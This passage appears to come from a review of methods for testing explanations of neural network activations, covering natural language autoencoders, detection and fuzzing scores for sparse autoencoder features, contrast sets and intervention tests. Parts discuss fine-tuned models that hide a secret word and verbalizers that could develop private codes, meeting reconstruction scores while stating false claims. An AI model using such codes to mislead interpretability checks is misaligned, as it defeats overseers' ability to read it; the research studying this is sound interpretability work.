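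This is compatible with the claim-deletion result, since deleting a claim shows only whether it adds anything. Swapping the claim for a close alternative tests discrimination, that is, whether the reconstructor needed that claim rather than the alternative. Dingeto also found that simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist. Much of the detail may never have been in the activation, in which case any such detail in a verbalizer's description would be a guess.

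Denamganaï measured how much NLA texts help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short accounts of what happened, then wrote up to eight altered versions of each, changing one or two claims. A second language model read the NLA text, but not the conversation, and chose an account. The score, which works like an AUROC, is the share of false accounts that the true account beats. It was 0.857 when the false accounts described other conversations and 0.615 when they were the altered versions.

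Even that is too generous, because something in the wording may give the true account away. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the NLA text of a different conversation, which produced a score of 0.563, and calculated how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right text covered:

gain = (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%

The gain was about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. A judge that read the Qwen conversations themselves gained almost 100%, so the lineups were not unreasonably hard. A simple classifier on the activations did little better than the NLA text, which again suggests that some of the detail is missing from the activation or hard to extract from it. The NLA text mostly helps a reader identify which conversation the activation came from, and helps only a little in deciding which of two similar stories is true.

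A short proof in the same paper shows that no reconstruction score could guarantee more. Take any one-to-one relabeling σ of texts, for example one that exchanges "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Let the verbalizer apply it to everything it writes, and let the reconstructor undo it before reading. The two changes cancel:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where AV is the verbalizer. Every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is the FVE, but a person who takes the words at face value now reads false claims. The proof concerns what is possible, and the warm start makes such a wholesale exchange unlikely. But Denamganaï cites an experiment that comes uncomfortably close. Researchers gave an NLA a warm start on deliberately implausible summaries. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, while judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%.

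Denamganaï also ran a test that bears on the clauses that worry Šekrst and Geld. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The answer alone didn't show which had happened, so a second run without the hint was needed to check. A simple classifier could tell from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, so the activation contained information about the cause of the model's behavior. But the NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its effect.

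NLA training rewards prediction, but the text mostly helps by distinguishing activations coarsely. An explanation that scores well is likely to be right about the subject and the kind of text. The score is much weaker evidence for the details, and on its own it is no evidence for claims about what the activation does.

### Beyond the training data

A simpler suspicion about NLAs is that the verbalizer merely guesses the passage and rewrites it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) allows a test of this because it used models that hide a secret word, which never appears in the text. It used twelve such models, made by fine-tuning four base models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. The base models' NLAs, used unchanged, still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, so their descriptions must draw on more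 than the words of the conversation.

Bazzani and Mossing provide similar evidence from ordinary documents. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read NLA texts about its own activations than when it read the document. The advantage depends on the model being fairly weak, as Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

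NLAs can also describe activations that no single passage would produce. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king − man + woman", and gave the result to NLAs for four open models. At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the texts named the expected answer ("queen"), and they hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. In most cases the answer can't have come from one of the added words alone. When the researchers kept only the analogies in which the third word's activation never led the NLA to name the answer, the combined activation still did so 77% to 82% of the time.

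The same study applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained for. The FVE fell noticeably only for the largest, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. This is useful because training a new NLA for every version of a model would be very expensive. The result is also evidence that the verbalizer has learned something general about how directions in the activation correspond to meanings, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is true. A text that names a hidden word once in every four to seven positions is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than as a measurement of what the activation contains.

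### Reducing false claims

If reconstruction doesn't penalize false claims, one remedy is to penalize them separately. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but an independent check showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted.

He also built small artificial worlds in which he knew the exact content of every activation. All five standard training runs in these worlds produced private codes, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false wording. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's texts, most of this dependence disappeared, while the dependence on true claims remained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, and Denamganaï found some evidence of shared conventions in Gemma's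 NLA but none in Qwen's. The risk of private codes therefore seems to vary from one pair of models to the next.

Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study so that simple classifiers can always read certain chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial worlds, descriptions from new NLAs then included these facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, they did so a little less than half the time, compared with almost never without this training. The method requires developers to decide in advance which facts matter and to change the model they want to explain.

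In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce the source text from an activation, rather than to reconstruct the activation. They then rewarded outputs that kept the right names and numbers and let another model answer questions about the text's gist and details. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail, though they did not include an NLA in the comparison. As a side effect, more than a third of the outputs from the version that did best on gist consisted largely of repeated phrases. An auditor who has the input also learns nothing new from a faithful copy of it.

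Bazzani and Mossing kept the NLA and added a judge. For the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus compared each text with the passage and several possible continuations, and gave more accurate texts a higher reward. The share of correct claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other evaluations. When they had penalized false claims throughout training, the texts instead became vague, which left less to get wrong but also made them less informative. For example, one NLA originally described a list of music genres as belonging to an indie blog in Washington, DC, while the version trained with the penalty called it a "music listing involving release or artist context".

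The judge could check only claims that the passage and its continuations could confirm or refute. It was told to neither credit nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the reward does not test the claims for which an auditor would consult an NLA.

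## The case for telling examples apart

Under the discriminative standard, Paulo and colleagues want an explanation to work as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into two classes. It does not have to yield any numbers. They think how strongly a feature fires matters much less than whether it fires, because features fire so rarely.

### Presence and strength

Paulo and colleagues argue that a predictor with only two values could capture most of such a feature's variance. Each prediction would be either zero, meaning that the feature does not fire, or the feature's average nonzero activation. Statisticians often model data with many zeros in the same way, with one component for the zeros and another for the size of the remaining values.

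A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a feature fires on a share q of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean m and standard deviation s. The total variance is

q(1 − q)m² + qs²

The first term comes from whether the feature fires and the second from how strongly. A two-valued predictor that is always right about when the feature fires accounts for the whole first term, so the share of the variance it captures is

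(1 − q)m² / [(1 − q)m² + s²]

For a very rare feature, the share of variance the predictor captures is almost exactly m² / (m² + s²). If s is half of m, that share is 80%, a correlation of 0.89. If s equals m, it is 50%, a correlation of 0.71. Rarity helps only modestly, since with s at half of m the predictor would still capture 67% for a feature that fired on every second token. The argument therefore also depends on the nonzero activations being fairly similar in size, which rarity doesn't guarantee.

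Their stronger reason is that any given feature is inactive on almost all texts, so an explanation has far more opportunities to be wrong on those texts. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, and its explanation wrongly picks out one inactive text in a hundred. Someone who relied on the explanation would get about 100 false alarms for every real case. Confusing an activation of 4 with one of 6 does little harm by comparison.

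### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five short texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In one example in the instructions, the explanation concerns American football positions, specifically the tight end. The right answer is 1 for a text about the Patriots' tight end and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the share of correct answers. It counts a text as active if the feature is above zero on at least one token, which the scorer doesn't have to find.

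Fuzzing tests whether an explanation can identify the active words within a text. Some words in each text are placed between markers, and the scorer judges whether every marked word fits the explanation. For the football feature, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are wrong. EleutherAI's first version of the test used only activating texts. It took seven from each tenth of the feature's activation range, marked the active tokens in five and marked random inactive tokens in the other two. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, also compares correct and random marks within activating texts. The scorer can't pass such a test just by recognizing the topic. But an explanation that names the right words and ignores their context can still score well, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running detection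 too.

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask for a verdict. A language model computes how probable the text x is after the explanation z, and again after a placeholder z̃, the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the explanation's information value for that text:

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

If the explanation raises the log probability of an active text from −70 to −62, its value for that text is 8. If it lowers the log probability of an inactive text from −65 to −66, its value for that text is −1. The explanation's score is the AUROC computed with these values as the ratings.

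Embedding scoring works like a search engine, with the explanation as the query. A small model converts the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between explanation and text serves as the text's rating, and the score is again an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion was not significantly better. (They also propose intervention scoring, which changes the feature and examines the model's output.)

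The paper estimates the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each by detection, fuzzing and simulation, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. It also compares each test's ranking of 81 explanations with a ranking based on human ratings. People rated the explanations on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text to describing the activation of its tokens.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
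|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | no estimate | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The lower figure for simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which companies with closed models don't provide. Without them, the scorer has to write a prediction for every token. The real cost gap may be wider, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection and fuzzing scores. If simulation needs the stronger model, it costs at least $31,500.

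The human ratings support fuzzing more than they support the discriminative standard in general, because detection agreed with people no better than simulation did. With only 81 explanations, a difference of 0.09 is weak evidence. Raters also judged how well an explanation fitted a text, not whether it would have helped them tell active texts from inactive ones. The scores may also be unreliable, since in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

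A test that needs little compute can cover more of a feature's range. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are on the word "buffer". An explainer given only those excerpts produced an explanation about things that separate or protect other things, which scored 0.74 on detection. An explainer given excerpts from the whole range produced one that also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. A test on the strongest activations alone would not have shown the difference. Sampling the whole range can also produce a worse explanation. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led to a vague account of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the explanation from the top excerpts scored 0.89.

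### What simulation leaves out

Paulo and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of simulation, the older method. They write that it traditionally uses only activating texts, but also that the standard sample mixes the top activating texts with random ones. The second description fits the studies by Bills and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, which both included random excerpts. When Paulo and colleagues compared simulation with their own tests, they ran it on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature.

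So simulation also uses inactive text, and its usual sample is fairly similar to the one for detection. The main difference is in the activating half, which Paulo and colleagues spread evenly over ten levels of strength. The inactive half is random in both cases, which is the weakest part of the discriminative approach.

### Choosing the contrast set

Random texts are easy to tell from activating ones, even with an overly broad explanation. For example, "the word *stop*" is too broad for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". But if one text in 500 contains the word, a random set of 100 inactive texts has about an 82% chance of not containing it, and the explanation would get a perfect score. If one of the texts did mention a bus stop, the explanation would get only that one of the 100 wrong.

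When EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing, it called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" and suggested taking counterexamples from similar features instead. Larger SAEs tend to split one broad feature into several narrower ones, so a feature often has neighbors whose directions are close to its own. Texts that activate a neighbor but not the feature itself make good hard negatives. In its first attempt, EleutherAI didn't fully account for features that fire together, and it put the results in an appendix.

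The researchers also tried a test without a contrast set, in which a language model writes ten new texts from the explanation and they check whether the feature fires on them. For a significant fraction of explanations, the feature did not fire. The explanation may have omitted essential context, or the model may have written poor examples. The test can also miss that an explanation is too broad. For instance, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", an explanation that mentions only "stop" could still pass if the model happened to write "don't stop" every time.

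Random negatives are still common. *DECODE*, from November 2026, uses them for its detection scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from the same month, reports results with both random and hard negatives. For randomly chosen features of ordinary SAEs on eight models, the average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random negatives and between 0.64 and 0.71 with hard negatives. Since 0.5 is chance, the best-explained models lost around half of their margin above chance.

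The harder test also removed a difference between the two models. When Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral scored them, the explanations of Gemma 2 9B's features had an AUROC of 0.83 with random negatives, and those of GPT-2's features had 0.75. With hard negatives, both had 0.68. The explanations of Gemma's features seem to have been better at indicating the general kind of text that activates a feature, but no better at separating the feature from its neighbor.

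McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features, and 82% of features shared a label with at least one other. Picking one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, or 9.5 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A label supplied 6.65 of those bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

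Some of this overlap is harmless. More than half of the repeated labels occur in more than one layer. Features in different layers may represent the same concept at different stages, and anyone using a feature knows which layer it is in. But all ten features labeled "she" came from the same layer and component. The experts also distinguished some features with the same label in their notes, recording that one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in scientific contexts.

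McCann points out that detection can't reveal such an overlap, because two features that fire on the same test texts and have the same label get the same score. In that extreme case the label is equally right for both, so the argument matters mainly for features that differ on texts missing from the test. For these he proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with its neighbors, the features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbor, the method pairs texts that activate only the original feature with texts that activate only the neighbor. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer, given the original feature's explanation, rates the original feature's text higher. With eight neighbors and four pairs each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as one detection score.

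McCann didn't run the test with a language model, but the hard negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* come close to it. The main differences are that its researchers chose neighbors by the direction of the feature and didn't exclude activating texts on which the neighbor also fires. Their results suggest that many explanations would do poorly on his test. McCann's alternative, which takes less computation, is to divide a detection score by the number of features with the same label. This is harder to defend, because it would divide the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label by about a hundred just because other layers also have plural-noun features.

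Hard negatives can come from inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones, as well as from other features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for such sentences and report that they are more effective at refuting overly broad explanations. But hard negatives can only show that an explanation is too broad. Showing that it is too narrow requires texts that activate the feature although the explanation rules them out. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) study features that supposedly represent reasoning but may only respond to wording that often accompanies it. They insert such words into other texts, and also use a language model to find counterexamples. A counterexample would be a text that is written like an argument and activates the feature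 but contains no reasoning.

A discriminative score means little without a description of its contrast set, because the same explanations can correctly score 0.83 with one contrast set and 0.68 with another.

### Writing labels with counterexamples

Contrasting examples can also help an explainer before any scoring. If a neuron's top images show cats in cartons, an explainer given only those images can't tell whether the neuron responds to cats or to cartons. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) pair each of a unit's top images with the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below average. A model that can read images then names what the top images have and the paired images lack. For 200 SAE features with three labels each, this produced 529 different labels, compared with 390 from the top images alone.

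Their second step, which gives the method its name, chooses among candidate labels. It represents images and labels as directions of length 1 in a shared space, and removes from each top image what it has in common with its counterpart:

v = φ⁺ − γ(φ⁺ · φ⁻)φ⁻

Here φ⁺ is the direction of the top image, φ⁻ is the direction of the contrasting image, and γ sets how much of their overlap to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose the first coordinate stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". The top image is at (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" is the better match. The contrasting image has only a cat and is at (0, 1). With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), so "carton" becomes the better match.

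In one of the study's own examples, the method relabeled a "spider" feature as "spider web". One of the top images showed a web without a spider, and the contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs. To test labels more generally, Bouanani and colleagues generated new images from each label and measured how strongly the unit fired on them. Activation was 14% higher with their labels than with labels from the same kind of method without contrasts, and 11% higher than with Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts.

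The weighted sums did better on a different measure, correlation with activations on real images, where they scored 0.28 against 0.26. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sums being fitted to the whole range of activations. Each method did best on the kind of test it was designed for. The contrastive method, which is built on hard contrasts, was also slightly better at telling images generated from a label apart from random images, but using random images made this an easy test.

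Contrasting examples can be too similar to the examples being explained. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Removing everything the two sets shared also removed most of what identified an elephant as an animal, so the method chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. When it removed only half (γ = 0.5), it chose "African elephant". In a model for diagnosing skin cancer, the two sets of images were so similar that full removal did worse than half removal throughout. This similarity affects writing labels more than testing them, because a scorer that compares two very similar texts loses no information about either.

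### Spotting the odd one out

A low detection score may mean that the explainer chose the wrong words, or that the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these two causes by leaving out the explanation. In their test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees four texts that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The active tokens are marked in the four activating texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

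People averaged 64% on 105 features from a small language model, and 78% when the four texts came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, and it usually scored somewhat lower, which suggests its scores didn't depend on patterns people can't see.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can state its meaning briefly. Intruder detection tests the feature itself, so it can't rank two explanations of it. But if people easily spot the intruders and a scorer given the explanation still can't tell active texts from inactive ones, the fault is probably in the explanation. Human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Part of this gap may be due to the marks, which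 intruder detection and fuzzing both provide but detection does not.

The intruders activate some other feature, but not necessarily a similar one, so a feature can score well on this test and still be hard to distinguish from its neighbors. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for the opposite error, also without using an explanation, by checking whether a feature fires on newly generated texts that resemble its activating examples.

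Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less computation. It checks whether a small embedding model places a feature's activating texts closer to each other than to inactive ones. After extra training, the embedding model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the human intruder scores, about the same as a language model's. Without that training, the correlation was only 0.42. The training used features with high fuzzing and detection scores, so the trained version is not entirely independent of explanations.

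One variant of the intruder test provides evidence on whether a feature's presence matters more than its strength. All five texts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of its activation range than the other four. If most features only marked whether one property was present, strong and weak examples would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. With one strong text among four weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong text was the clearest example of the pattern and one of the weak ones looked more out of place. Paulo and Belrose rule out the idea that most features both have a single meaning and are simply on or off. Strong and weak activations often occur on recognizably different texts, and an explanation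 scored only on whether it predicts that a feature is active can omit that difference without losing points.

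## The case for testing explanations by intervention

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all compare an explanation with activations recorded while the network ran undisturbed. Paulo and Belrose call this approach "entirely correlational". The interventionist standard also requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the unit. The philosopher James Woodward makes a similar demand of explanations in general. Feldhus and Kopf consider such tests the most rigorous available.

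### Encoded and used information

A network encodes a piece of information if it can be recovered from the activations, and uses that information if later computations depend on it. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a property, such as grammatical number, from the activations. A good detection score likewise shows that a unit's activation carries information about the property in the explanation, but not whether the rest of the network uses that information.

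*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their main task doesn't require them. To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed it from the activations and measured the effect on behavior. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that how well a probe can recover a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the task.

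Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied the distinction to neurons. They used three methods to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual model by their relevance to attributes such as gender and tense. Two methods relied on probes, and the third compared each neuron's average activation across the values of the attribute. They then altered the top-ranked neurons to see whether that attribute changed in the model's word predictions. The third method was not the best for probing, but it identified more of the neurons that the model used. The neurons that were best for probing overlapped only partly with those the model used.

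Probe and intervention results can differ in either direction within one network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Probes alone would have given the wrong idea of both the middle and final layers. Interventions alone would have shown where the answer could be changed, but not what information was there.

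### Testing OpenAI's best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, brought this distinction to bear on automatically written explanations. They took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and first tested them without any intervention. (They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than the figure OpenAI gave.)

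For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. The researchers used these sentences to test whether the neuron fires wherever the explanation implies it should. To test whether it fires only there, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

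The average precision was 0.64, so the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the strings that fitted their explanations. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that did activate them fell outside the explanations. The F1 score combines the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 averaged 0.56, against 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. Its correlation with the simulation score was −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and within that top group a higher score was no sign of a more accurate explanation. The range was too narrow to show whether a score of 0.8 is better than one of 0.2.

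GPT-4 had described one neuron, for example, as firing on days of the week. The neuron fired on them only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, described as firing on small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on big or major ones. The test is harsh in one respect, because OpenAI's explainer was given only each neuron's strongest activations, while the test counted weak activations as much as strong ones. That may account for some of the activating strings that the explanations missed, but not for the strings that fitted an explanation and left the neuron inactive.

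The intervention test asks whether a neuron carries the concept in its explanation to the model's output. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a neuron whose explanation is "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is". An interchange intervention on this neuron has three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
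3. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

In symbols, the explanation passes on a pair of prompts if

τ(M with a ← z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where b is the base prompt, s is the source prompt, a is the neuron, z is its activation on s, and τ reads the relevant behavior off the model M. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

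Because concepts are usually spread over many neurons, the experiments changed groups of neurons. Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, and devised two tasks for each. One location task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". GPT-2 XL could already do all the tasks, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by the confidence with which GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%.

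When researchers used GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit, the edits had about as much effect as editing the same number of random neurons. Only the neurons chosen for numbers did better. The researchers could not change the model's behavior in any task by editing a single neuron.

Selecting neurons with high activations on the words that expressed the concept and low activations on the other words in the test prompts worked far better than both other methods. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This method is also correlational, and it resembles the discriminative standard. It had the advantage of using the test prompts, which GPT-4 never saw. Even so, the result is stronger evidence against GPT-4's explanations than against using correlation to find causes. An explanation that separated the activating words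 from the others might have led to the right neurons.

"Fires on years" can correctly describe when a neuron is active even if changing the neuron has no effect, and OpenAI had claimed no more than that. The interventionist objection applies when someone reads the phrase as a description of what the neuron contributes, which anyone planning to edit the neuron has to do.

### Scoring the effect on the output

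Paulo and colleagues accept the point for SAE features, although they designed detection and fuzzing. Their intervention scoring tests whether a description fits what a feature makes the model write. The model under study continues a prompt twice, once normally and once while the researchers amplify the feature. A scorer then reads each continuation and computes how probable the description is as an account of what the passage contains an amplified amount of. The score is

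S = Eₓ[E log p(z | i) − E log p(z | g)]

Here x is a prompt, i is a continuation with the feature amplified, g is a normal continuation, z is the description and p is the scorer's probability. The inner averages are over continuations, and the outer average is over prompts. If the description "reputation" has a log probability of −9 after a normal continuation and −6 after one with the feature amplified, that pair contributes 3.

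Surprisal scoring, which Feldhus and Kopf also list as a causal test, involves no change to the feature and is as correlational as detection.

Scores are only comparable if the interventions are equally strong. A large enough change can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and the effect is then very easy to describe. A feature could get a high score merely because someone had amplified it more. Paulo and colleagues therefore define the strength of an intervention I by how far it moves the model's next-token probabilities:

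σ = Eₓ[D(p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x))]

where p and p_I are the probabilities without and with the intervention. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each feature, the researchers adjust the amount of amplification until σ is within about 10% of a chosen value.

The descriptions are also based on the feature's effects. The explainer receives ten prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers amplified the feature, and summarizes what the feature promotes. The scorer uses 30 other prompts. All of them end at the first token on which the feature fires, and the continuations are at most eight tokens long.

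Testing by intervention suits what Paulo and colleagues call output features, which cause some easily described property of the model's output. In their example, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, amplifying the feature makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature tends to fire where a word about reputation is likely to come next. One word is enough to describe its effect, but to describe where it fires in terms of the input, an explainer would have to work out what the model is about to write, which means approximating most of the model's computation up to that layer.

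In the same layer, fuzzing scores and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Fuzzing tested a description of each feature written from activating texts, while intervention scoring tested a different description written from the feature's effects. The correlation therefore suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show how well a description written from activating texts predicts the effects of an intervention. In early layers, there was little correlation because intervention scores were low for almost all features.

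The scores seem to measure something real, because trained features scored higher than features from a randomly initialized SAE and higher than the same trained features with their descriptions shuffled.

If what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output, it makes sense to ask for a description of each. *From Input to Output* (2026) looks for explanations of the form "input context X leads to output pattern Y" and scores the output part by the measured change in each token's score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports separate input and output scores. For the output score, the researchers hold a feature at a high value while the model writes, and a judge model answers a multiple-choice question on whether the resulting text matches the description. The choice between predicting and distinguishing therefore applies to outputs too, since researchers can use an intervention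 to test whether an explanation predicts the size of each change or only whether it identifies the right match among several candidates.

### Cost and the choice of unit

Interventions take a lot of computation. A single pass over 10 million tokens records the activations of every feature in an SAE, and researchers can reuse the recording for any number of explanations. Intervention scoring has to run the model separately for each feature. Two continuations of up to eight tokens for each of 30 prompts add up to as many as 480 new tokens per feature, or about 63 million for an SAE with 131,000 features. Searching for the right intervention strength takes still more computation. This is a good reason not to test every feature by intervention, but someone who means to rely on only a few dozen features can still test those.

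A more serious objection to the neuron experiments, which Huang and colleagues share, is that one neuron may be the wrong thing to test. In another experiment, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of several neurons in a layer to recognize the strings that fitted an explanation. With one neuron, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.60 if GPT-4 had given the neuron a similar explanation and 0.29 if they had picked the neuron at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. Much of the information was evidently available almost anywhere in the layer. If a concept is spread so widely, swapping one neuron's activation may not change the model's answer, even though the neuron normally contributes to it, because the other neurons keep their old values.

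Networks can also compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers disabled attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Later components partly made up for the loss, and how much they did so varied with the input. If changing a unit has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. It is still good evidence that changing that unit alone will achieve little, which may be all that someone planning an edit wants to know.

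Testing SAE features avoids some of the difficulty, because a feature is a direction across many neurons. But Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that SAEs may divide one concept among several features, so an inactive feature doesn't mean that the information is absent. Features also bring a complication of their own. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and an experimenter who edits a feature and then puts the rebuilt activation into the model changes two things at once. The remedy is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

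h′ = h + W₂(z′ − z)

where h is the original activation, W₂ contains the SAE's directions, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. The reconstruction error then stays as it was.

### The right answer by the wrong route

A successful intervention can mislead too. Researchers want to know how the network works when they leave it alone, but the intervention may put it into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the circle. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle.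 Each neuron takes the value 1 naturally, but they never do so together. Interchange interventions on single neurons make this kind of swap.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. The trouble starts when it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network that chooses between classes A and B from four numbers, and answers A if any of three hidden units is active. One of the units computes

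max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero on every natural example of either class. The natural examples of A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Applied to the first example of B, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network answers A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because the normally silent unit now has the value 0.5. The two units that recognize natural examples of A are both at zero. The experimenter would conclude that the added direction is how the network represents A, and for this example the conclusion would be wrong.

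Paulo and colleagues fix the strength of an intervention, but this does not ensure that the model could have reached the resulting activation by itself, because their σ measures only how far the output has moved. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15.

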